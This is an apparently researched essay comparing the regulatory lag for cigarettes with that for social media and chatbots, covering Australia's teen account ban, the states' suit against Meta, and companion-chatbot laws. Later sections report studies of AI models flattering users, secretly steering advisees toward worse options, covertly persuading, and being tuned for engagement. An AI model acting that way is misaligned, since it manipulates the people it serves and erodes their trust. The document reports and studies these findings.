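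Trans fat was also easy to replace and nobody was attached to it, so customers did not have to change their behavior or even know about the rule. Smokers had to give up something they craved, and for most of the twentieth century no substitute satisfied them as well.

Having few producers should also shorten the lag, because a government can then change what millions of people consume by regulating a few companies. But it also makes it easier for companies to resist together, as the American tobacco executives did in 1953. Having few producers probably helps most when they can comply without losing many sales, as food manufacturers could by removing trans fat but cigarette companies could not, because they needed people to keep smoking.

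The lag for alcohol was short even though some of these conditions were missing. Drinkers were attached to it and thousands of distilleries made it, yet American drinking fell by about half within roughly 14 years of the founding of the first national temperance society. It helped that families could see the harm the same evening. Four products are too few to tell how much each condition matters.

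Sugary drinks declined much faster where manufacturers changed their recipes than where families had to change their habits. In the decade to 2013–14, the share of American children who had a sugary drink on a given day fell at a rate that implies a half-life of about 25 years, and the half-life for adults was about 33. In Britain, manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid a tax, so families could keep buying the same brands. The share of drinks there with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters had a half-life of about two years.

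## Is the response to social media and chatbots any faster?

Once social media was in mass use, governments took about a third as long to adopt strong measures against it as they had with cigarettes, and rules for chatbots have come sooner still. The effect on use has been small so far. Three months after Australia banned under-16s from having social media accounts, most of them were still on the platforms. But many people say they would like to leave social media if everyone around them left too, so a ban might have a much larger effect if most teenagers complied.

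### Fifteen years to a ban

Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and by about 2011 half of American adults used a social network. If mass adoption dates from around 2010, the first strong national measure, Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, came about 15 years later. Parliament passed the ban on November 28, 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and it took effect on December 10, 2025. For cigarettes, the same interval lasted from about 1920 to 1968.

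Earlier limits were weak. After a 1998 US law on children's privacy, platforms set a minimum age of 13, but younger children could get past it by entering a false date of birth. In 2023 Utah passed a law requiring parents' consent for minors' accounts. The state replaced it after the industry sued, and a federal judge blocked the replacement in 2024.

Australia acted faster mainly because it did not wait for proof. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence that social media harms adolescents as largely correlational, with links that are often weak and vary from person to person. With cigarettes, more than half a century passed between Adler's suggestion of a link to lung cancer and the Surgeon General's report. The shorter lag for social media therefore partly reflects a lower standard of proof, and some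 critics call the alarm a moral panic.

The ban was also politically easy, because it restricted people too young to vote and about two thirds of Australian parents supported it. Parliament passed it about a week after the government introduced it, even faster than the British Parliament passed the failed Gin Act of 1736. Much of the practical work came later. The regulator published its guidance for platforms in September 2025, less than three months before the ban began.

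### Apps that users would pay to lose

Economists usually assume that people who keep using a product benefit from it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this assumption for TikTok and Instagram. They looked for product market traps, their term for products that people feel pressure to use because others use them, even though they would prefer the products did not exist.

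The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on three situations, each lasting four weeks. In the first, the student would deactivate an account while everyone else stayed on the platform. In the second, the researchers would also ask the other participants at the university to deactivate theirs. In the third, all the participants on campus would deactivate together, and students could say either how much they would need to be paid for this or how much they would pay to make it happen.

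The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers told them that they might later receive a randomly chosen offer for deactivating, which would apply only if their earlier answers implied they would accept it. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief on the experiment by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), gives the average values. A negative value means that students would pay to be without the platform.

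| Average value of four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, if everyone else stays | $55 | $47 |
| Users, if others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Users, if the whole campus would leave together | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users and nonusers, if the whole campus would leave together | −$43 | −$9 |

The average TikTok user would have to be paid $55 to give up the app alone, but would pay $24 for the whole campus to lose it. Being the only one off TikTok is therefore $79 worse for that user than living on a campus without it. For Instagram the difference is $53. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. When asked about a maps app, which has no social side, only 5% of students wanted a world without it.

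Individual restraint works poorly against this kind of trap, even for someone with perfect self-control. A student who quits TikTok alone loses something worth $55 to her, while a rule that removes everyone leaves her $24 better off. Students who joined a voluntary pact would be tempted to break it, because access was still worth $39 when the researchers were asking others to leave. Temperance societies faced the same problem, and public pledges helped.

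The experiment leaves some doubt about how many users are trapped. Judged by what they would pay for a campus-wide shutdown, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. But when the researchers asked whether they would prefer a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. Bursztyn and colleagues note that the two measures are correlated for individual students, but the first suggests that TikTok has more unwilling users and the second suggests that Instagram does. Taking a four-week break with classmates is also different from losing an app permanently.

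College students are not typical users either, and some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the problem because they founded Nomo, a company that works with businesses such as large retailers to encourage groups to spend time off social media together. The researchers do not favor a ban for adults, since many students in their sample enjoyed the platforms and wanted to keep them. They prefer rules against features that make life worse for people who stay away, such as hiding comments from anyone without an account.

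### Australia's ban after three months

The Australian law requires platforms such as Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. A company that fails risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face none. Children can still watch whatever a platform shows to people who have not logged in.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and again in March and April 2026. According to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one in the previous four weeks fell by only about a twentieth, from 85.9% to 81.5%. The survey had no comparison group, but children tend to use social media more as they get older, so the ban may have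 reduced use slightly more than these figures suggest.

Most Australian children who kept their accounts despite the ban did so with little effort, whereas drinkers under Prohibition had needed smugglers and hidden stills. Half of these children said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said that a platform had guessed their age wrong. About 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. Few had used a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country.

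Some children moved to platforms outside the ban. The share using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and children also reported using messaging apps and online games more often. A child who swaps an hour of TikTok videos for an hour of messages to friends may be better off. A clearer drawback is that the share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

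Barnes and colleagues found more evasion among older children. They surveyed 436 adolescents, aged 12 to 16 when the ban began, and surveyed 408 of them again about three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Depending on age and platform, 15–19% had used a fake account and 9–29% had used someone else's. The most common age check they met was simply a question about their age.

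To measure the ban's effect, Barnes and colleagues compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be very similar, except that the law covers only the younger one. They found no significant difference in daily use. But only 87 participants were close enough to their sixteenth birthday for this comparison, and the confidence interval runs from −92 to 83 percentage points, which covers almost any effect a law could have. They had planned the study to detect a difference of 45 points, far more than most public health measures achieve.

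The researchers' simpler figures are a little more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. The gap between the groups grew from 2 points to 20, as one would expect if the ban had some effect. However, the older group had only about 100 members, and the researchers had planned to rely on a different comparison. About half of those aged 12 and 13 used social media every day both before and after the ban.

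The regulator has also given more favorable figures. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (June 2026) reported that account ownership had dropped from 49.7% to 31.3%. Barnes and colleagues mention that the regulator also surveyed parents. If the larger fall comes from parents' answers, it may be overstated, because a growing number of parents did not know what their children were using.

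### Too few to make it worthwhile

Only about one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 complied with the ban, according to BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a brief on a survey by Bursztyn and other researchers. Teenagers said they would consider complying worthwhile only if about two thirds of their age group did so. This is what the campus experiment would predict. A ban that most teenagers ignore leaves those who comply in the worst position, because their friends are still on the platforms without them.

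The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who worked on the survey, discusses it in the Harvard Gazette's *Would social media ban for children work here* (2026). Teenagers broke the rule largely because they saw so few others following it, and classmates saw those who complied as out of the loop. The two-thirds threshold is much higher than the 25% in Centola and colleagues' naming experiment, probably because breaking with the group has more serious consequences here, such as missing weekend plans made on Snapchat.

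Expectations have begun to shift, however. In the regulator's survey, the share of children who said that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who said that kids without it are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allow (17.3%, down from 22.6%). Children who are now 9 or 10 may also find the ban easier to follow than those who had to give up accounts, because not all of their friends will be on the platforms when they are old enough to want to join. The ban could therefore work better by setting a norm for new users than by making existing users quit, much as the decline in smoking owed much to young people who never started.

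Stronger enforcement could bring more teenagers over the threshold at once. In March 2026 the regulator flagged Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for possible breaches. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that to win a case, the regulator must prove that a platform lacks proper systems for keeping children out, not just that some children still have accounts. By July the regulator thought it was unlikely to win such cases, because it could not compel the companies to hand over key documents (Maguire 2026, *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases*).

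The Australian government plans to give the regulator wider powers and raise the maximum penalty to A$99 million, according to the Prime Minister's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*. Even that is small for the largest companies. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in about US$164 billion in 2024, so it earned the original maximum penalty, roughly US$35 million, in about two hours.

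Meta says it removed 1,536,000 accounts belonging to under-16s in the first year of Australia's ban, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (December 6, 2026). That number is surprisingly large, since Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15. Meta had reported more than 500,000 removals by January 2026, but the regulator's survey two months later found that the share of these children with an Instagram account had fallen by only 2.3 percentage points, and the share with a Facebook account by 1.2. That is about 70,000 accounts in total, if each child had one account on each platform. The number of removals is a poor measure of how many children have left, because many of the removed accounts may have been spares or long out of use, and some children probably signed up again with a new date of birth.

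Age checks can have a larger effect when every visitor has to pass one. Barnes and colleagues cite research showing that access to pornographic websites in the UK fell by 30–50% after age checks became compulsory. Some of that fall may not be real, because VPN sales also rose sharply.

Other governments did not wait for Australia's results. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye were all advancing similar laws. France's National Assembly has voted for a minimum age of 15, and the British government has announced a ban for under-16s with additional restrictions. Reddit is still challenging Australia's law in the country's highest court, where a government lawyer defended it in November as a modest and justified limit on political expression.

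### Phones at school

A school is one of the few places where an adult can take a whole group offline at once. A student who gives up her phone in class doesn't miss her classmates' posts, because they aren't posting either. Bursztyn and colleagues report that 34 US states and the District of Columbia had restricted phones in schools by early 2026. Worldwide, about 40% of education systems had bans by the end of 2024.

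The best evidence on phone bans concerns grades. Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen (2025) ran a randomized trial with almost 17,000 students at ten colleges in India, where staff collected phones before some classes and not others. Grades rose by 0.086 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Lower-achieving students gained more. Beland and Murphy (2016) had found a similar average improvement of 0.064 standard deviations when English secondary schools banned phones, but those schools had chosen when to introduce their bans.

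Figlio and Özek (2025) found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban in a large Florida school district, especially among Black students, as schools punished those who broke the new rule. By the second year, suspensions had fallen back and test scores had improved. Students also had fewer unexcused absences, which may explain much of the improvement in scores.

There is less evidence that school bans make teenagers happier or reduce their total phone use. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 students at 30 English schools. Those at schools with strict rules spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but they did not use them significantly less overall, and their mental well-being was no better. The schools may have differed in other ways, since the researchers did not assign the rules. Still, a ban that covers six hours leaves teenagers the evening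 to catch up on what they missed. School bans are best seen as a way to protect lessons, which they seem to do with modest success.

### The states against Meta

In October 2023, 33 American states jointly sued Meta in federal court, and other states filed their own suits. They accused the company of designing features such as endless scrolling and constant notifications to keep children on Facebook and Instagram, while telling the public that the apps were safe for them. They also accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

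In August 2026, Meta settled with the states for up to $18 billion, about six weeks of its 2024 revenue, and agreed to change the design of its apps. The 1998 tobacco settlement was more than eleven times as large, even before adjusting for inflation, but it restricted how companies marketed cigarettes and did not require them to change the cigarettes themselves.

The design changes could matter more than the money, but they are harder to enforce. A state can easily confirm a payment, but it cannot judge whether an app has become less compelling without data that only the company has. Meta can change its apps every week, and if it gives up one feature that keeps teenagers scrolling, it can look for another that the agreement does not mention. Cigarette makers did something similar with "light" brands.

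The lawsuit may have had an effect long before the settlement. Eleven months after the states sued, Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default, limit who can send messages, and silence notifications at night. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings. Meta was also facing new laws and pressure from Congress at the time, so the change cannot be credited to the lawsuit alone.

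### Chatbots

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its launch, partly because OpenAI did not check users' ages. The authority could act this quickly because it was applying an existing privacy law. OpenAI restored the service within about a month, after it began asking users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent, though a child could pass this check by giving a false answer.

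Laws written for chatbots came within about three years of ChatGPT's launch. They concentrate on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or romantic partner. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. Companies must also have a procedure for responding when someone mentions suicide. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

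California's law has applied since January 2026. It has similar rules on suicide and requires companies to remind users they know are minors, every three hours, to take a break. Companies must also take steps to keep their chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for minors, and people harmed by a violation can sue. The governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms.

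Other governments have used broader rules. Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required companies to keep companion chatbots from having sexual conversations with children or encouraging them to harm themselves. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

These laws are mild compared with Australia's account ban. A teenager who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every evening would never see California's reminder to take a break. A company also has less reason to find out a user's age if its duties begin only when it knows. California has tried to fix this with another law, which will require phones and app stores to tell apps a user's age range from January 2027. A reminder that a companion is not human may also do little for someone who already knows that.

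The strictest limit came from a company. In November 2025, about three years after its product launched, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its invented characters, which were its main feature. It did this after families had sued, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after months of talking to one of its chatbots. No large social media company had voluntarily withdrawn its main feature from minors in its first 15 years.

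OpenAI has also moved faster than the social media companies did. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued over his suicide. It brought in teen accounts within four years of ChatGPT's launch, while Instagram took almost fourteen years to introduce them. OpenAI could copy measures other companies had already developed, as Singapore did with other countries' tobacco controls. It also faced parents, lawyers and legislators who had learned from social media what to look for.

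The collective trap is probably weaker for companion chatbots than for social media. A teenager can give up a chatbot without being left out, because the conversation is much the same whether or not her friends use one. That should make individual limits and parental controls more useful. Homework is an exception, because a student who avoids chatbots may fall behind classmates who use them. But social norms are harder to apply to private use. Friends notice when someone smokes or posts, while nobody else may know that a boy spends his nights talking to a chatbot.

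Australia's account ban does not seem to have pushed many teenagers toward AI companions, at least at first. In Barnes and colleagues' survey, 23–40% of each age group said they had spent less time with AI companions since the ban, and only 8–12% said they had spent more. These answers rely on teenagers' memories, and they include 16-year-olds whom the ban did not affect.

### Faster measures, uncertain results

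Societies can adopt a measure quickly and still take decades to reduce use or harm. Both steps were slow for cigarettes, but adopting measures has become much faster for social media and chatbots. Asterisks again mark dates that are a matter of judgment.

| | Cigarettes | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass adoption | about 1920* | about 2010* | about 2023* |
| First major measure | 1968* (US) | 2025 (Australia) | 2025* (New York) |
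| Years between | about 48 | about 15 | about 2 |
| Use afterward | share of adults who smoke halved about every 27 years | down 5% in three months among Australians aged 10 to 15 | no measured fall |

Australian children's use of the restricted platforms fell by 5% in three months. American smoking fell by about 2.5% a year, so it took two years to fall as much. The fall in account ownership was equal to more than eight years of the decline in smoking. But platforms removed many accounts at once when the law took effect, and a single drop does not establish a trend. Use could keep falling as enforcement improves, or it could recover, as drinking did under Prohibition, as teenagers open new accounts.

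The effect on harm is even harder to assess. Most children in the regulator's survey reported little or no change in their well-being, and 65.4% said that the ban had made no difference to them. But most of them were still using the platforms, so these answers cannot show whether leaving would have helped. The most serious harms from chatbots, such as suicides, are rare, so a state would need years of records to tell whether its law had prevented any.

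Researchers can at least find out sooner than they could with tobacco. Australia's regulator recruited more than 4,000 children before the ban began, is surveying them again in November and December 2026, and plans another round a year later.

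## Could products optimized by AI change faster than society can respond?

Companies already use AI to redesign products every few weeks, and sometimes every day, which is faster than any government writes rules. If use of such a product doubled every year, people could accumulate as much exposure to it in about 10 years as they did to cigarettes between 1900 and 1964. But faster redesign does not guarantee a more engaging product. In recent tests, AI tuning made new chatbots noticeably more engaging, while individual improvements to a mature video app each increased the time people spent on it by less than half a percent. AI also changed people's political views more than expert human persuaders did, though most of that effect was gone within a year.

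### Speed and selection

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. Using the same metaphor as Graham, they write that a society needs cultural "antibodies" against the risks of new technologies, meaning a broad understanding of what the risks are and how to handle them. Over the past few decades, people have slowly grown warier of spam, online radicalization and addictive social media. AI makes subtler versions of all three possible, including clever propaganda bots and digital romantic partners that people find enchanting. Antibodies against those will take time to develop, and AI will be changing the culture in the meantime.

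In A/B testing, a company shows different versions of a product to random groups of users and keeps the version that works best. This has already made online content more addictive, and AI systems could create and test far more versions than people can. Kulveit and colleagues expect conspiracy theories and polarizing stories to become more compelling in the same way. Faster change would give people less time to learn from one harmful thing before the next arrived, and customs that took centuries to develop could disappear before anything replaced them. Such rapid change would be dangerous even if human taste still decided what spread, because people can love things that hurt them.

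Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI could change which ideas survive. Until now, ideas and customs have lasted only if people remembered them and passed them on. A custom that badly harmed its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others, which set a rough limit on how harmful a lasting custom could be. AI systems can now write and spread ideas too, so an idea might last mainly because AI systems reproduce it easily. An early example is Sydney, the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

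*Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) illustrates the old limit on harmful culture with a disaster in southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman prophesied that the ancestors would return and drive out the British if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. They killed about 400,000 cattle, about 40,000 people starved, and the belief did not survive. Kulveit compares it to a virus that kills its hosts too quickly to spread. A virus that lives mainly in another species can keep spreading even if it kills the people it infects. Similarly, culture that spread mainly among AI systems could be arbitrarily bad for people. Kulveit thinks mass self-destruction is less likely than ideas that persuade people to devote their resources to spreading them.

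Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa people to spread, yet those ideas have not evolved to destroy the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. Ideas that don't depend on people at all may likewise not evolve to harm them. Such ideas can still do damage, but their independence from people is no particular reason to expect the worst.

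Another reader noted that social media platforms already spread ideas whether or not the people who believe them prosper, and that this has not caused a catastrophe so far. If the harm builds slowly, people should have time to coordinate, especially with AI advisers. The reader guessed that the chance of a catastrophe was about 10% if people had trustworthy AI advisers.

Others argued that people who kept their wealth and had loyal AI systems could shut out harmful ideas unless AI became superhumanly persuasive. Kulveit replied that ordinary persuasion is enough. The philosopher William MacAskill, for example, is not superhumanly persuasive, but he helped build a movement that convinced many people to give away money and change careers. Kulveit also argued that wealth doesn't protect people, because culture shapes what they want to do with it.

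For commercial superstimuli, I find the argument about speed more important than the one about selection. A company that sells a companion chatbot still needs living customers, but that need rules out only products that kill quickly. Cigarettes killed many of their users and still sold well, because smokers bought them for decades before dying and young people replaced those who died. If AI removes the need for living users, the change will matter most for ideas and movements, and only once AI systems produce and consume a large share of culture.

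### How much exposure fits into the lag?

A simple model illustrates why speed matters, though it is not a forecast. Suppose exposure to a product grows exponentially at a constant rate *g* and an effective defense arrives after *L* years. Total exposure over those years is then proportional to (e^(*gL*) − 1)/*g*.

Cigarette consumption doubled about every 10 years, so *g* was about 0.069. *L* was 64 years, from 1900 to the Surgeon General's report in 1964. The formula gives a total exposure of about 1,200 times the exposure in the starting year. For a product whose consumption doubles every year, *g* is about 0.69, and total exposure reaches the same multiple in just under 10 years.

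Delay also adds more exposure when a product's use grows faster. Philip Morris once delayed a government risk assessment by two and a half years. At the rate cigarette use grew, a delay that long adds about 19% to total exposure. If use doubles every year, it multiplies the total more than fivefold.

Use cannot keep doubling forever. Doubling every year for ten years would increase use roughly a thousandfold, which is possible only for a product that starts with very few users. Cigarette consumption grew about 80-fold before it peaked. The last column of the table shows the results if use of the new product also levels off at 80 times its starting level.

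| Time for use to double | Years to match the cigarette total, with unlimited growth | Years to match it if use levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 64 | 64 |
| 5 years | 37 | 40 |
| 2 years | 17 | 25 |
| 1 year | 10 | 20 |

With this ceiling, even a product that everyone adopted on the first day would take 15 years to match the cigarette's total. Faster adoption can therefore shorten the time available for a response from 64 years to 15, but no further. That is still little time, since Australia took about 15 years to adopt its first strong measure against social media.

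The model also equates exposure with harm. An hour with a chatbot may do far less damage than a pack of cigarettes, and some users will benefit from it. Long use by a few people may also do more harm than short use by many. The model counts 10,000 people who smoke for 30 years as equal to 300,000 who smoke for one year, although the first group will suffer far more lung cancer. The model also assumes that the product stays the same, and AI makes that assumption less realistic than any of the others.

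### Products that change, vary and persuade

AI-speed optimization means automatically designing, testing and tailoring products over days or hours instead of years. Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, already does something like this. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on the app's home page and learns from shoppers' clicks every day. In a ten-day test, daily updates led shoppers to click its suggestions more often.

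Rapid product changes make harm hard to study. If a company replaces its chatbot every five weeks, it will have released about 20 newer versions by the time a two-year study of one version ends, and it can reply that the product has improved. Cigarette makers redesigned their products too, but over years, and smokers still inhaled smoke, so older studies stayed relevant.

The speed at which products change matters less if the harmful feature stays the same. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Evidence that flattery was harmful would therefore have applied to all 11, and probably to their successors.

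Tailoring products to each user causes a different problem. Researchers could count packs of cigarettes, and neighbors knew what they were objecting to, because every smoker of a brand got the same product, whereas a chatbot responds differently to each user. It might encourage one lonely man to call his sister and agree with another that his sister is unbearable. A study that records only hours of use would group these men together and could find no average effect even while one of them was getting worse. Friends and relatives also have no common product to disapprove of, though they can still object to the habit. One reader of Kulveit's essay also saw an advantage in tailoring, since a single destructive belief is less likely to spread through a society where everyone watches and reads different things.

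Products may also persuade the people who are supposed to judge them, including their users. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Some of the advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. They shifted people's preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. Even so, between 76% and 87% of the people who used these advisers called them helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the honest adviser. A regulator who relied on complaints would have heard little about the dishonest ones.

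Experts are open to influence too. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyze data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Such specialists might one day judge whether a chatbot harms its users. At each of four decisions about the analysis, the agent favored one of two defensible options, picked at random. The experts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

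Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the experts might have resisted bad advice. The danger is that if most researchers who studied chatbots used the same company's agent, their separate studies could all be biased in the same direction, without the company having to fund scientists as tobacco companies did.

### What tuning does to engagement

The most detailed record of AI tuning comes from Meta, which lets users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chat with invented characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the model behind them. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict these choices, then trained the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scored highly. They tested each new version of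 the chatbot on a random group of users for a week, collected the new conversations and repeated the process.

Between August 2024 and April 2025, Meta deployed eight new versions this way, about one every five weeks. Seven of them increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in breadth, which measures how regularly people use the characters, and a 19.4% rise in depth, which measures how much they use them when they do. If each of the eight versions had raised depth by 10% and every gain had lasted, depth would have more than doubled in nine months. Nie and colleagues report a clear upward trend in total engagement, but they say the new models do not explain all of it. A one-week test also cannot show whether people were responding mainly to novelty.

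Novelty seems to matter a good deal to how engaging people find a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions "relationship-seeking". These versions joked, expressed feelings and tried to build a bond with the user, while others were cool and formal. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

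People's desire for the chatbot did not fade in the same way. Users of the relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder when the conversations ended, and after a month they were more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of other users. Of all participants, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cool one, one more person follows this pattern. These are modest shifts in questionnaire answers, far from addiction, but they suggest that a company relying on one-week tests will overestimate how much people will like a warmer chatbot and miss how attached some of them will become.

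Companies can tune a chatbot for more than engagement. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) describe tuning Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of them. They trained a model to predict how users would behave after each reply, then tuned Ash toward a weighted mix of 26 signals, including whether users gained an insight and whether they came back. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, the tuned version raised the share who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points. Its users also expressed more positive feelings and more insights.

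A company that cared only about retention could have rewarded the chatbot solely for getting users to agree with it. In simulated conversations, this produced 95% of the predicted gain in retention. Real people also favored flattery in research on sycophantic models, which included two experiments with 1,604 participants. They rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

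A product that seems dangerously attractive can turn out to be less habit-forming than a word game. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned some people to a companion chatbot and others to word games. In a survey four weeks after the trial ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using the chatbot, while 62% of the word game group said they had kept playing. Only 130 people answered the survey, and none of them had chosen a companion for themselves.

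Many people do choose AI for company. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their British participants before the trial, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Younger adults were more likely to have used AI this way. Most of these users chose general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than products designed for companionship. Kirk and colleagues also cite reports that up to 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions.

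Usage figures cannot show how AI companions affect their users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) provides some evidence by following chatbot users over time. Among 439 people who answered a second survey, those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were later more socially engaged with the chatbots. Sustained companionship also predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. But the study did not assign people to use a companion, so something else, such as a breakup or an illness, could have led to both more chatbot use and less human contact.

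### Persuasion in the laboratory and in daily life

AI now persuades people better than human experts do, at least in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000, but AI still changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

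AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across the kinds of persuader, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people were very bad at telling when a persuader was making things up.

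When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of a conversation with AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but people who talk to the same chatbot every day might be persuaded again before the earlier effect fades.

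Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested nearly that situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. It moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a political argument.

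This is the best evidence yet against the fear of slow, hidden manipulation, but it is more relevant to elections than to attachment to AI companions. Many people may seldom discuss politics with a chatbot, while a company that wants people to keep using its companion can use every conversation to make the next one more likely.

Real-world evidence is also reassuring so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, yet there is no sign of the models changing minds on a large scale. This is weak evidence, because covert persuasion is meant to go unnoticed. But Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that turning this ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to read and reply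 for about 14 minutes, whereas most people outside a study would close the window.

### Is addictiveness getting harder to increase?

If each improvement is harder to find than the last, faster testing may not make products much more addictive. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with hundreds of millions of daily users, has been tuning its service for years. *From Bootstrapping to Sequence Modeling* (2026) reports that a new AI model for choosing which page each user sees first increased time on the app by 0.37%. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes an earlier improvement that increased daily use by 0.08% and weekly retention by 0.02%, and its developers considered even that retention gain highly significant. Kuaishou would need about 190 lasting gains of 0.37% to double the time people spend on its app, while a new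 chatbot making gains of 10% would need only seven or eight. Free time is also limited, so an app that already takes up much of the evening has little room to grow.

The chatbot studies suggest the same thing. When Zhu and colleagues let their system choose the best of 2 replies, predicted retention rose by 1.0 percentage point. Choosing from 64 replies raised it by 3.7 points, so 32 times as many replies produced less than four times the gain. However, the gains showed no sign of reaching a ceiling, and the users were simulated.

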